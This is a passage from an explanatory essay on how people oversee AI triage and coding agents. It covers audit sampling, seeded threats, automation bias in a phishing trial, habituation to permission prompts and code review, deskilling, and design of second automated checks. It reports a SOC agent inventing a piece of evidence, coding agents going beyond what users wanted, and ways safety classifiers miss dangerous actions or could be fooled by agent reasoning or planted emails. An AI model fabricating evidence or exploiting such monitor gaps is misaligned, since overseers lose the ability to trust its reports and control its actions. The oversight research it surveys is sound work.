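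Auditors also need to work without seeing the agent's verdict. Grossman and Cormack compare reviewers who know the earlier decision to Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from questioners who knew the answer. They argue that if auditors can see or guess a document's earlier classification, the resulting estimate could be wrong by any amount.

If the audit contains only emails that the agent closed, auditors will soon realise that the expected answer is "harmless", even if the verdict is hidden. The team can mix in some escalated emails and remove the agent's notes from every email. It should exclude the escalated emails when calculating elusion, since they aren't part of the random sample of closed ones.

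The audit should also cover the whole process. Grossman and Cormack point out that the recall figures of successive imperfect steps multiply. If a keyword search finds 70% of relevant documents, software keeps 80% of those, and human reviewers recognise 75% of the remainder, the team finds only 42% of the relevant documents. In a SOC, version B escalates 80% of reported threats. If analysts recognise 90% of the threats they receive, the SOC stops only 72% of reported threats. Both figures exclude threats that no employee reported.

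A second AI model could reduce the work by grading every closed email, with people checking a random sample of its grades. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) tested a similar approach in simulations of agents doing various tasks. People labelled a random 12% of the new cases, and the researchers used those labels to correct the automatic judge's errors. The estimates were off by about 0.02 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 600 labels from earlier cases instead, the error was 0.188, and even with 4,800 it was 0.077. The 600 labels were spread so thinly that the types of case with enough labels made up, on average, only 20.9% of the new cases.

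An error of 0.02 is small for an agent that succeeds at, say, 70% of its tasks, but much too large for measuring elusion, where versions A and B differ by 0.003. A second model is probably more useful for choosing which closed emails people should read. Suppose it marks 500 of version B's closed emails as doubtful, including 30 of the 40 missed threats. If people read 150 of the doubtful emails and 150 of the others, they will find about nine missed threats, compared with about one in an ordinary audit of 300.

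With this method, the team checks only 150 of the 9,300 emails that the model classified as safe. Even if all 150 are harmless, by the rule of three, up to 2% of the 9,300, or 186 emails, could still be missed threats. The team has found more mistakes but has a weaker guarantee about the emails that neither model flagged.

### Planting known threats

Random audits are inefficient because nearly every email in them is harmless. A team can avoid this by seeding, which means planting threats whose answers it already knows among the live alerts and counting how many the agent catches. If the agent's recall on threats of this kind were only 95%, its chance of catching 59 out of 59 would be

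0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

or just under 5%. So 59 seeds, all caught, support the claim with 95% confidence that recall is at least 95% on threats of that kind. Fifty-eight would fall just short. A plan that allows for one miss needs 93 seeds.

Version A, whose true recall is exactly 95%, would pass this test only about 5% of the time, and an agent with 99% recall would pass 55% of the time. If the seeds resembled its real threats, version B would miss about 12 of the 59 and almost certainly fail.

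Seeded attacks may not resemble real ones. Teams usually base them on attacks already caught or methods they have read about. The agent may have lessons about those same attacks, and its makers may have tested it on similar ones. Attackers also change their methods to get past current defenses. For example, Chen and colleagues' skills for suspicious programs caught all the earlier threats but missed 19% of later ones.

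The calculation also treats the 59 seeds as independent draws from the kind of threat in question. Fifty-nine copies of one fake invoice with different names would test only one case. If the team uses about ten seeds for each of six kinds of attack, catching all ten of one kind supports a recall of only about 74% on that kind. The team should report results for each kind rather than one figure for "phishing".

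Seeds must also follow the same path as real reports. Inserting them directly into the agent's queue skips the reporting tool and any filter that closes alerts before the agent sees them. The links and attachments must be harmless but still look dangerous to the agent, which can be difficult. Afterwards, the team should remove the seeds from its statistics. It should also keep any corrections about them out of the agent's memory, or the agent will learn to recognise the test.

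Seeds and audits therefore work best together. Seeds measure recall on known kinds of attack fairly precisely and with modest effort, while a random audit gives a rougher measure but can find attacks that nobody thought to plant. Seeds can also help keep analysts attentive, but only if they are planted among the alerts that people review.

### What analysts kept from an agent's drafts

Even when people review every case, their behaviour may not show how accurate an agent is. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) records this behaviour in unusual detail, from about 14 months of fieldwork in a university security operations centre (SOC). Two doctoral students trained and worked there as junior analysts, then used what they had learned to build an agent called the Companion. It reads a ticket (the record of an alert), searches the SOC's logs and outside databases,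 and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It can't close tickets or change any system, so a person makes every final decision.

In the last four months, Banstola and colleagues also let other analysts use the Companion if they wished, but only those whom the SOC's managers considered more experienced. This restriction was meant to reduce the risk that mistakes would go unnoticed. They compared the agent's draft with the analyst's final report on 108 tickets. Six analysts had worked on these tickets, but three of them handled 100.

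The analysts reused text from the draft on 98 tickets (91%), word for word on 35 and in part on 63. They agreed with the agent much less often. Their final verdict matched the agent's on 72 tickets (67%), and they kept the agent's recommendation on 74 (69%). On the other 34, they deleted the recommended action and filed a report saying that no action was needed.

Analysts also deleted the agent's statements of uncertainty from 26 of the 40 alerts it had called uncertain, and closed those 26 as harmless. Many of these decisions were probably right. Fifteen of the 26 concerned the same warning about a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Both attackers and students with their own devices use this service, and the analysts knew how common student use was on their network, while the agent did not. Still, someone who later read one of these reports could not tell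 that the investigation had left a question open.

When analysts disagreed with the agent, they nearly always chose a less serious verdict; they chose a more serious one on only two tickets. In all seven outright contradictions, the agent had called the alert malicious and the analyst closed it as harmless. Banstola and colleagues consider six of these judgement calls and one a clear error by the agent, which had treated a malware sample in the alert's reference links as if it were on the computer.

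The published counts also imply that analysts accepted all 38 of the agent's verdicts that an alert was harmless. All 38 may have been correct, since most alerts in a SOC are harmless, but any wrong one could hide a missed threat. Even if independent experts rechecked all 38 and found no mistakes, the true error rate for such verdicts could be as high as one in 13.

### Why the analysts copied more

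How much text analysts reused depended heavily on how the Companion presented its findings. At first it reported its database search results in words. The results were correct, but analysts didn't want to rely on them, and one insisted on repeating every search by hand. Analysts normally attached screenshots to their own reports, so the researchers had the Companion capture an image of each page it consulted.

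Banstola and colleagues say that the largest increase in use during the study followed this change. Analysts had used the Companion on only three tickets in the more than four weeks before it, and on 105 afterwards. In the last four weeks, the Companion handled 47.9% of the SOC's tickets. Analysts kept at least some of its screenshots on 95 of the 105 later tickets. The median similarity between the drafts and the final reports rose from 50.0% to 96.7%, but the researchers treat this comparison as descriptive because there were only three earlier tickets.

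The reason given for the screenshots is sound, because a language model can invent a search result and an analyst reading the draft can't tell it from a real one. The model in this system could produce only text, and a separate program captured the images from the original websites, so an analyst could confirm a result at a glance. But a screenshot proves only that the website displayed the result, not that the agent searched in the right places or drew the right conclusion, or that the analyst looked at the image before filing it.

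Reuse also varied with the agent's instructions. Analysts could write their own, covering the order of the investigation and the layout of the report. Median similarity was 98.2% on the 55 tickets that used personal instructions, compared with 69.8% on the 38 that used the original default. Banstola and colleagues conclude that analysts trusted the agent more as they shaped its behaviour.

Their own data suggest another explanation. Partway through the study, the researchers added a revised default that changed only the report's layout and left the investigation as it was. On the 15 tickets that used it, the median similarity was 94.2%. Analysts may simply copy more from a report that is already in the form they want, however accurate it is. (A report written from scratch still scores about 50%, because it names the same machines and addresses.)

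Differences between analysts could also explain the pattern. Those who wrote instructions may have already liked the agent or handled easier tickets. Banstola and colleagues don't compare the same analyst's reuse under different instructions, so they can't separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of the analyst. Use was also voluntary, so analysts may have brought the Companion the tickets they expected it to handle well. The instructions, the tools and sometimes the model also changed during the study.

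### Whether the analysts stayed vigilant

Banstola and colleagues argue that their observations ease the worry about overreliance. The analysts distrusted the reports until they could check the searches. They changed verdicts and recommendations they disagreed with, and on 12 tickets they supplied details about a device or user that the agent had failed to find. They also added at least one image of their own to 51 tickets, which suggests they often did some work themselves.

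In the most striking example, the agent invented a piece of evidence, a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any of its search results. Nothing in the draft distinguished the address from a real finding, and the analyst discovered this by asking where it had come from. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts didn't trust the agent blindly.

One discovery is weak evidence that the analysts were vigilant in general, because we can't calculate a catch rate without knowing how many errors there were. The researchers reviewed the records of all 108 tickets and noted no other invented evidence, which counts in the analysts' favour. But they were classifying how analysts had used the drafts, and didn't reinvestigate the alerts. If the agent had missed an attack and the analyst had agreed, they would have counted the ticket as a matching verdict.

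Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts "were not independent evaluators for accuracy", because they had seen the agent's reasoning before deciding. The researchers suggest hiring other analysts to redo some of the tickets. Until someone does, the rates of agreement (67%) and disagreement (33%) can't be treated as the agent's accuracy and error rate.

The evidence on time saved has a similar weakness. The three main users estimated that the Companion saved them time, and Banstola and colleagues put the saving at 30% to 50%. The system recorded how long each assisted ticket stayed open, but the times for manual work were the analysts' own estimates. One analyst had estimated that manual work took 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, and then took a median of 20.6 minutes with the agent. Another said the saved time allowed deeper analysis. That may be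 true, but the time records can't distinguish deeper analysis of the difficult parts from less checking of the rest.

The analysts also had reason to be cautious, because the Companion was an experiment without official approval and they used it at their own risk. Banstola and colleagues say that trust might change if a SOC formally adopted such a system. Some dependence had already developed within four months. Near the end of the study, the analyst who had used it most said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

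## How people's checking changes once an agent works well

Researchers studied people's dependence on automation long before language models existed, at first mostly in aviation. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As a system takes over more of the work, its operators lose practice and lose track of the situation, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to step in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this now applies to people who supervise AI agents.

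Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on two related problems. Complacency means monitoring a machine too little, and it sets in when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do for an analyst with a long queue of alerts. Automation bias means following a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. They attributed both problems to how people direct their attention. Experts were as susceptible as beginners, and simple practice or training did not remove either problem.

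### Microsoft's phishing trial

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a randomised trial at Microsoft that measured how an agent's verdicts affect security analysts. Bono recruited 167 professional analysts from outside the company and gave each 25 emails to classify as malicious or not. The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which experts judged 11 malicious. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.

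Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. The 52 in the control group received their emails in random order and had no help from AI. The 56 in the "aware" group saw the agent's verdict on each email with a short explanation, and the emails the agent classified as malicious came first. The 59 in the "blind" group received emails sorted the same way, but saw no verdicts and did not know an agent had sorted them.

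The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono planted errors to see whether analysts would catch them. Every queue contained one real threat marked as harmless and one harmless email marked as malicious, each with a plausible explanation. For example, a phishing email that imitated a Microsoft 365 message came with the agent's explanation for a genuine one. With these errors, the agent was right about four of the five emails it marked malicious and 19 of the 20 it marked harmless. Bono told the aware group to expect about that accuracy.

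Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many threats per minute, and their F1 score rose from 0.53 to 0.93. Microsoft promotes the agent with the 6.5 figure, but that figure measures speed. The share of threats analysts found rose only from 79% to 88%.

Both gains assume that the agent automatically closes emails it doesn't mark malicious, as it does in the product. In the trial, the aware group judged all 25 emails. To calculate the gains, Bono counted only their verdicts on emails the agent had marked malicious and used the agent's verdicts for the rest. With auto-closing, analysts no longer have to read seven or eight harmless emails for every threat. By comparing the aware and blind groups, Bono attributes 83% of the gain in speed to this filtering and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations.

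The highest figures also assume that the agent makes no errors. Analysts then see only real threats, so they can't raise a false alarm and their precision is always 100%. Bono also calculated that analysts found 3.1 times as many threats per minute with an agent that had 80% precision and recall, in a queue where a fifth of the emails were threats. They found 70% of the threats, compared with 79% in the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

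The trial also shows how often analysts went wrong on each kind of email when they read the whole queue:

| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts' mistake | Without the agent | With its verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Malicious | Judging it harmless | 18% | 12% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | Judging it malicious | 48% | 54% |
| Harmless | Harmless | Judging it malicious | 35% | 14% |
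| Threat | Harmless (planted error) | Judging it harmless | 17% | 46% |

Analysts who saw the verdicts missed 46% of the threats that the agent had marked harmless, compared with 17% in the control group. Each analyst received one such email, so that is about 26 of 56 analysts, compared with 9 of 52.

False "malicious" verdicts had much less effect. Analysts accepted 54% of them, but the control group judged 48% of the same emails malicious, and the difference was not significant. The aware group spent 53% longer than the control group on malicious emails. Bono concludes that analysts were not "rubber-stamping" the agent's malicious verdicts. That may be right, but each analyst saw only one such email, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13 points below the control group's to 24 points above it.

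Analysts probably still read many of the emails that the agent judged harmless, but wanted stronger evidence before they contradicted it. On these emails, their false alarm rate fell by 60% (from 35% to 14%), while the share of threats they caught fell by 35% (from 83% to 54%). If they had copied the agent's verdict on some emails without looking and judged the rest as usual, both rates would have fallen by the same proportion.

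Whether this was overreliance depends on how much worse a missed threat is than a false alarm. On the 20 emails the agent marked harmless, analysts who saw its verdicts each raised about four fewer false alarms and missed 0.29 more threats on average, or about 14 false alarms avoided for each extra missed threat. Analysts in the trial earned four points for recognising a threat and one for recognising a harmless email, so they scored better by deferring to the agent. In a SOC that considers a missed threat 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the same behaviour would do more harm than good.

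But the trade-off improves as the agent gets better. If only one in 1,000 of the emails it marked harmless were a threat, and analysts behaved the same way, they would avoid more than 700 false alarms for each extra threat they missed. Bono takes the trial as support for auto-closing these emails, since analysts who read them mostly agree with the agent.

Fatigue may explain some of the gap between 46% and 17%. The aware group always saw the planted threat among the last 20 emails, while the control group could see it at any point. The blind group saw emails in the same order as the aware group but without the verdicts, so its miss rate would help separate the effect of fatigue from that of the verdicts. However, Bono compares miss rates only for the aware and control groups.

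Radiologists make similar mistakes. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. In another experiment, 27 radiologists received suggestions that they believed came from AI. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Both experiments contained far more errors than a working system would make, so the drops may be smaller in practice.

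The problem also occurs with human advice. Sánchez also cites a study that gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice misled them about equally in both cases.

### Approving one command after another

The phishing trial gave each analyst only 25 emails and stated the agent's accuracy at the start, so it couldn't show how checking changes with experience. Coding agents provide more evidence because they may ask for approval dozens of times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command.

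Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. One permission prompt in each session displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

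Anthropic compared the testers with its own classifier, a program that reviews commands automatically. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only six that it would have let through. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default for many customers, so it had a commercial reason to show that manual approval works badly. The setting may also have made the testers careless, since they weren't working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted.

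It is also unclear how much of the fall from 17% to 5% was due to habituation. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show the command, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the beginning. Even if habituation caused the whole fall, it would explain only a small part of the problem, because about 83% of testers approved the command when it came early. Most of them apparently never read the prompts closely, perhaps because of habits from their own work.

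In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. They may still be checking carefully, since perhaps only 3% of the commands deserved refusal. But they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. This is partly because people reject plans for many reasons besides safety, such as preferring another approach. The higher rejection rate also suggests that they do read a request when it concerns a decision they care about.

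According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about a certain kind of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. If a SOC asked its analysts to approve each closed email individually, some of them would probably look for a similar shortcut.

### Habit or justified trust

Approving a command takes a second, but reviewing code takes longer, and people do it partly to find mistakes. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied reviews of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that someone else has to accept. The study covered 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents over about seven months in 2025.

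When each person's reviews were sorted by date and divided into ten equal groups, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest group to 42.4% in the latest, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

One possible explanation is habituation, in which people stop looking closely after many uneventful reviews. Reviewers may also have had good reason to approve more of the agents' code, either because it had improved or because they had learned that it was usually sound. Workload may have contributed too, since the typical delay between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which probably reflects a backlog rather than slower reading.

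Yu and colleagues rule out some simpler explanations. The agents' pull requests did not get smaller, so reviewers weren't approving more just because there was less to read. Reviewers also hadn't become more lenient in general, since the approval rate for changes written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. That comparison is also imperfect, because agents may have taken over the routine changes and left people with the difficult ones.

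Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that a reviewer with justified trust would approve more changes but inspect them as closely as before. This argument is weak because many comments point out problems, so a reviewer who reads just as carefully will write fewer of them if the code improves. Justified trust is also a good reason to spend less time inspecting an agent's work.

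A follow-up gives some support to the more favourable reading. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) analysed the wording of 10,104 comments from the same reviewers. It found no steady decline in the variety of vocabulary, the amount of technical detail or the share of comments that asked a question or called for action. The average length stayed nearly the same from start to end, at about 17.5 words. People wrote fewer comments, but those they wrote were as substantial as before. The analysis does not cover the changes they approved without comment.

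To tell habituation from justified trust, one would need to know how many faults the reviewers let through, and neither study measured that. An invented example shows why the approval rate can't settle it. Suppose that reviewers approve every sound change and reject a faulty one only if they spot the fault:

| | Changes with a fault | Faults reviewers catch | Approval rate | Approved changes with a fault, as a share of all changes |
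|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10% | 80% | 92% | 2% |
| Better agent, equally careful reviewers | 5% | 80% | 96% | 1% |
| Better agent, less careful reviewers | 5% | 40% | 98% | 3% |

If reviewers become half as good at catching faults, more faulty changes get through than at first, even though the agent makes half as many mistakes. The approval rate still rises, and by more than it would with careful reviewers, so a manager who looked only at approval would prefer the worst of the three situations. A falling override rate in a SOC can mislead in the same way.

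Experienced users may change how they check an agent's work instead of checking it less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between messages from the user) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

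This is plausible, but the data only partly support it. An agent that doesn't stop for permission probably works longer at a stretch, which gives people more time to interrupt it. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. People also interrupted for other reasons, such as the agent being slow or having already done enough. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to be those who liked the agent from the start. And the figures don't show whether the interruptions came in time to prevent damage.

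Security analysts also have less chance to supervise an agent by watching it work and interrupting. A programmer can watch the agent and often finds out quickly when the program fails to run. When a triage agent wrongly closes a phishing report, the analyst has nothing on screen to interrupt.

### Why people stop checking

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI, eight of them students, about times when they had accepted an AI's work without evaluating it properly. Some had deliberately checked less when the task mattered little, when they were in a hurry, or when the AI had already done well several times. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped checking, often when something went visibly wrong. One participant became more careful after the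 AI cited an article that didn't exist.

These accounts fit both habituation and justified trust. But when people resumed checking, it was often because they had seen a mistake, and some mistakes stay hidden.

Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment on hidden mistakes with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, and contained a fault that the tests didn't detect in the other two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that code could pass the tests without meeting every requirement.

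Participants fixed the hidden fault in only 28 of 71 attempts (39%). In 34 of the 43 unsuccessful attempts, they still rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator of success than confidence. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

Few of the failures came from not checking at all. In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants did something beyond running the required tests. But they checked a risk specific to the task in only 40, and the check produced evidence of the fault in only 35. In five of those 35, the participant didn't recognise what the evidence meant.

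In one task, for example, the agent's code was supposed to calculate a customer's bill but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task didn't reveal the fault. A participant could find it by entering a charge with an equal refund and seeing that the balance wasn't zero. An analyst who opens a reported email but doesn't check where its link leads makes the same mistake as a participant who only reruns the example, and might sincerely report having checked the email.

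Visible failures seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a task with a hidden fault came immediately after one where the tests had failed, participants fixed the fault in 12 of 24 attempts. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. But those 11 attempts came from six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so this result is only suggestive. Overall, participants fixed about 40% of hidden faults whether or not they had already seen a visible failure.

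Halfway through, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants which of their first three solutions were correct. The share of hidden faults that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they were better at recognising the faults. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since everyone saw their results at the same point and there was no comparison group that didn't see them. Analysts rarely get this kind of feedback on the emails an agent closes.

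Programmers who were more skilled in Python also fixed more of the hidden faults. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

### Whether people lose the skill to check

If people need skill in the underlying work to check it well, an agent that does the work for them could gradually make them worse at checking. The best-known evidence for this kind of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland, comparing procedures done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software with those done without it in the three months after. According to Sánchez, doctors found at least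 one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures before the introduction and 22.4% after.

The software may not have caused the fall. Sánchez points out that the mix of patients could have changed between the two periods, or the season could have made a difference. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the software arrived, from 795 to 1,382 (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Overworked doctors might have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill.

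A later trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

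| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found polyps more often while they had the software. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that this group did no better or worse after losing the software than before getting it. The experienced doctors' results didn't change significantly at any stage.

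Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors did the unaided procedures during the same months that they used AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once people work without AI again. That would be of little help to a SOC, which is closer to the situation in the Polish study because it will normally keep using its agent while its analysts need to check it.

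The Norwegian trial also doesn't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. And the software hadn't helped those doctors, so they may never have relied on it.

Doctors in both studies kept examining patients themselves, with or without software. Analysts whose agent closes most reports lose much more of their practice. Bono's trial hints that this practice matters. Analysts with less than a year's experience found eight or nine percentage points more of the threats than their seniors did. Bono thinks this is probably because junior analysts spend more of their working day on reported emails.

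Newcomers may be affected most. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a job with an AI agent may never develop the skills to take over when it fails. An analyst who joins a SOC after the agent has started closing harmless reports may see very few genuine benefits notices, and so have little idea what a normal one looks like.

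## Deciding what people should still check

People tend to agree with an agent's verdict when they can see it, and they tend to stop reading if they have to approve every step. A SOC therefore has to choose where its analysts' attention is most useful. Analysts can review everything the agent decides or only what it escalates, and they can also check a random sample of the alerts it closes. A second automated check can handle routine review and pass doubtful cases to a person.

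### Whether the agent should close alerts by itself

Bono makes the best case for auto-closing emails that the agent judges harmless. Analysts in the phishing trial who saw the agent's "harmless" verdicts missed nearly half of the threats planted among those emails. Reading each email took about 1.8 minutes and gave less protection than a manager might expect. If the agent closes these emails, analysts can spend that time on likely attacks.

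Whether the SOC then catches more threats depends on the agent's recall. Analysts confirmed 88% of the real threats that the agent had marked malicious, so with auto-closing the share of all threats caught is

agent's recall × 0.88

Analysts without the agent caught 79% of attacks. Auto-closing matches that rate when the agent's recall is 0.79 / 0.88, or about 90%. Below that recall, auto-closing still saves a lot of time but lets more attacks through.

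The trial supports hiding the verdict as strongly as it supports skipping the check, because analysts who saw no verdicts caught 83% of the planted threats, compared with 54% for those who saw them.

The main objection to closing alerts without audits is that the SOC can't find out whether its agent's recall is above 90% or far below it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a similar choice for errors in American food-assistance payments. Even with AI that caught every error it was able to detect, 21 jurisdictions would reach their error target if staff reviewed only the cases it flagged, compared with 27 if staff also carried out ordinary reviews. With weaker AI, the numbers fell to 17 and 25. The combined approach lost fewer jurisdictions because ordinary reviews also find errors in cases the AI didn't flag, including kinds of error it can't detect.

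### The price of finding a missed threat

In the earlier example of a month with 10,000 reported emails, version B of the agent closed 9,800 of them, including 40 threats. The next table estimates what analysts would find among those 9,800, using the times and error rates from Bono's trial. The estimates again assume that a second model marks 500 of the emails as doubtful, including 30 of the 40 threats.

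| What analysts read | Missed threats they find | Their time | False alarms they raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 hours | 0 |
| A random 300, verdicts hidden | 1 | 12 hours | 105 |
| The 500 doubtful emails, verdicts hidden | 25 | 20 hours | 165 |
| All 9,800, verdicts shown | 22 | 294 hours | 1,370 |
| All 9,800, verdicts hidden | 33 | 392 hours | 3,420 |

The second model makes the largest difference, but only because we assume it detects three-quarters of the threats the agent missed. If it tended to miss the same kinds of threats as the agent, it might detect almost none of them. The random sample finds few threats, but it is the only low-effort option that can reveal this failure.

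The time it takes to find one missed threat is

t / (q × d)

where t is the time per email, q is the share of closed emails that are threats, and d is the chance that an analyst recognises one. For version B with verdicts shown, this is 0.03 hours / (0.0041 × 0.54), or about 14 hours. Version A missed only 10 threats, so finding one would take about 54 hours. If just 20 of the 10,000 emails were threats and version B still missed a fifth of them, it would take about 138 hours.

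A SOC that would spend two working days to stop one attack should therefore read everything version B closes, but not everything version A closes. Replacing B with A would be better still, because A catches 30 more threats and adds only 40 emails to the analysts' queue.

These figures are probably optimistic. Analysts in the trial had screenshots and link tests ready for each email, and one in five of their emails was a threat, compared with one in 245 here.

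The harm a mistake does also depends on whether people can undo it. An analyst can reopen an alert that was wrongly closed, but the attack continues in the meantime, and reopening the alert won't recover a stolen password. More drastic actions can be easier to reverse. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in SOCs. One analyst was relaxed about an agent locking the wrong account, because an administrator can unlock it the next day. A manager was more worried about an agent isolating a critical server or blocking a partner's domain, which would interrupt business at once.

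### Using a second automated check

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second check for a coding agent. Actions that only read files skip the check, as do edits within the project, which people can review and reverse later. For everything else, a fast filter decides whether to block the action, and leans towards blocking. A slower check then reasons step by step about whatever the filter blocked.

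The fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But adding the slower check also let more dangerous actions through. The share missed rose from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true figure for the full system could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

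A triage team might prefer to send everything the fast filter flags to a person. A false alarm would take up a couple of minutes of an analyst's time, while in coding it interrupts the agent's work.

Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the check, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something. A SOC can do the same by giving the second model the email and the log entries without the first agent's reasoning. Anthropic also hides the web pages and files the agent has read, because they may contain instructions planted by an attacker. A triage check has to read the suspicious email, so it can't use this protection. An email written to fool the first model may therefore fool the second too, especially if both are built on the same underlying model.

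The second check clearly beat routine approval in the experiment with 1,053 testers. But Anthropic says that the check doesn't replace careful human review on "high-stakes infrastructure", and that people who already review every action carefully may be less protected if they switch to it.

### Judging before seeing the verdict

Having people record their own judgement before they see the agent's can make a human check more independent. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people must think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did. However, people trusted and liked these designs less, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution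 Plans* (2026) lists frustration and extra mental effort among the drawbacks.

Later results are mixed. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forms of cognitive forcing did not reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-rays first and then saw the AI's opinion. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with a drop of 9.6 points among students.

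Making their own judgement first evidently doesn't stop people from being swayed by an AI if they can still change their answer. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) made their own estimates from tissue images, but after they saw the AI's estimate, their final answers gave the two roughly equal weight. They moved towards the AI's estimate whether it was better or worse than their own, and more so under time pressure. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes recording people's estimates first, but treats it as an open question whether this reduces harmful reliance or makes people cling to a wrong first answer.

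A SOC can avoid both problems by letting someone else settle disagreements. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately, and a second person decides when they disagree. This was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, except when people's own accuracy was no better than a coin toss. People often failed to follow correct advice, while the second person often sided with the AI when it was right.

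In breast screening, two radiologists traditionally read each scan. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a trial that replaced the second radiologist with AI. The trial found about as many cancers with half as many separate human readings, but 38% more cases needed discussion to settle a disagreement.

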